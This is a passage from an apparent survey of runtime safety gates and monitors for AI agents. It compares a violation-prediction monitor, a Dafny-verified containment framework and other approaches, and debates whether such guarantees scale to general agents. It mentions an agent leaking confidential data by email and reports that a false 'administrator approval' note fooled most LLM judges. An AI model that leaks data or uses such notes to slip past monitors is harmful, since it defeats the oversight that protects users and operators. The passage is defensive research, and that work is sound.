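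Failure can still be avoided after a point of no return in this sense, because the estimate describes only what the agent tends to do. An agent that has read a confidential file can still refrain from sending it, and a gate that blocked the email would prevent the leak. The estimate is useful as a warning, but it doesn't identify the last moment when intervention could work.

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor detected 94.7% of violating runs in a test set, on average 3.7 steps early, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the others. Much of this performance may come from knowing the type of task. In the full dataset, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task would catch 180 of the 186 violating runs (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the other 171 (11.7%). The labels are also crude. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that sending an email after reading sensitive data could count as a violation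 even if the agent had removed the sensitive parts.

#### A framework with a machine-checked proof

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the software around the model. It applies Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to PocketFlow, a small framework for running agents. The proof assumes the model may return any action in the interface, so it doesn't depend on the model's training or intentions.

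The verified rules allow the agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. The framework rejects any other action, and a rejected action has no effect. The proof covers single events and safe states, but not whether the agent can still meet its obligations later. For example, the limit on steps could stop the agent halfway through a job.

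If someone supplied a control-invariant set as the condition that every step must preserve, the same kind of proof would rule out dead ends.

| Work | What it checks | Effect of stopping or blocking | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues | estimated recoverability | can be fatal | simulation tests |
| Baheri and Wei | risk of reaching an unsafe state | halting is always safe | statistical bound |
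| Ray | whether the history has a compliant continuation | blocking has no effect | proof, if the facts it relies on are correct |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori | predicted violation, from a summary of the history | not modelled | simulation tests |
| Moon and Varshney | each event and the safe state | rejection has no effect | machine-checked proof |

### Can this work for general-purpose agents?

The guarantees above cover short lists of tools. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI, such as Dalrymple and colleagues, expect people to be able to build world models and specifications for much more general systems. Critics doubt that either can cover an open setting, where an agent can run any program or write to anyone.

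If the model used to compute recoverable states omits a possible effect of an action or a relevant rule, the gate can admit states from which the system cannot recover. Omitting an action that could have rescued the system is less serious because it only makes the gate stricter.

The advocates' best argument relies on this asymmetry. A gate can use any control-invariant set, so designers can model one part of the world, overestimate what might go wrong there, and forbid everything else. Baheri and Wei do this on a small scale in how they treat actions missing from the logs. Designers can also change the world so that more states are recoverable and they have less to predict. For example, a cloud provider could keep deleted volumes for 30 days, and a company could store backups where the agent has no access or hold outgoing mail for an hour.

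Language models may also reduce the work of writing specifications and proofs. Moon and Varshney used them to generate the specification, the model of the framework and the proof, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny then checked each part in under three seconds.

The critics' best argument is that a general-purpose agent's useful actions lead to states that nobody has modelled. If an agent emails a supplier, a short list of possible replies will omit something, while a complete list would include a cancelled contract, a lawsuit and an email with malicious instructions. If the gate has to guarantee safety against all of them at every step, the robust kernel may be empty, as it was for the drifting machine when the bound on disturbances became slightly too large. Narrowing the agent's tools avoids this, but Moon and Varshney point out that a framework offering a general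 command line can guarantee no more than the command line does. The PocketOS deletion suggests that even one call to a documented service can have effects its user didn't expect.

Specifications have a similar problem. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their method because these depend on what the model's words mean. Even checking whether an email contains personal data requires a fallible judge. When Ray added a short note falsely claiming administrator approval to the text shown to 11 judges, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them. Generating specifications automatically can also hide gaps. In one run by Moon and Varshney, the generated specification omitted the program's important effects, so one safety property was true only because it applied to nothing. The specification still passed all their quality checks and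 the proof.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states an impossibility theorem for gates in its title. A version of the claim, in which safe programs are those that run for ever, follows from Turing's result that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts. Running a program is enough to confirm that it halts. If a sound finite rulebook could also certify every program that runs for ever, we could run any program while searching the rulebook's proofs, and we would eventually learn whether it halts. Turing's result rules this out, so every sound rulebook fails to certify some safe programs.

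Advocates can accept this theorem, because a gate is allowed to reject a safe program that it can't certify. The theorem would be a serious objection only if the rejected programs included ones people need. The argument about unmodelled effects is stronger, because it concerns ordinary actions such as sending an email. To answer it, advocates would need to show a gate that lets an agent do useful work with open-ended tools and whose list of possible effects still covers what happens. None of the five projects in the table attempts this.
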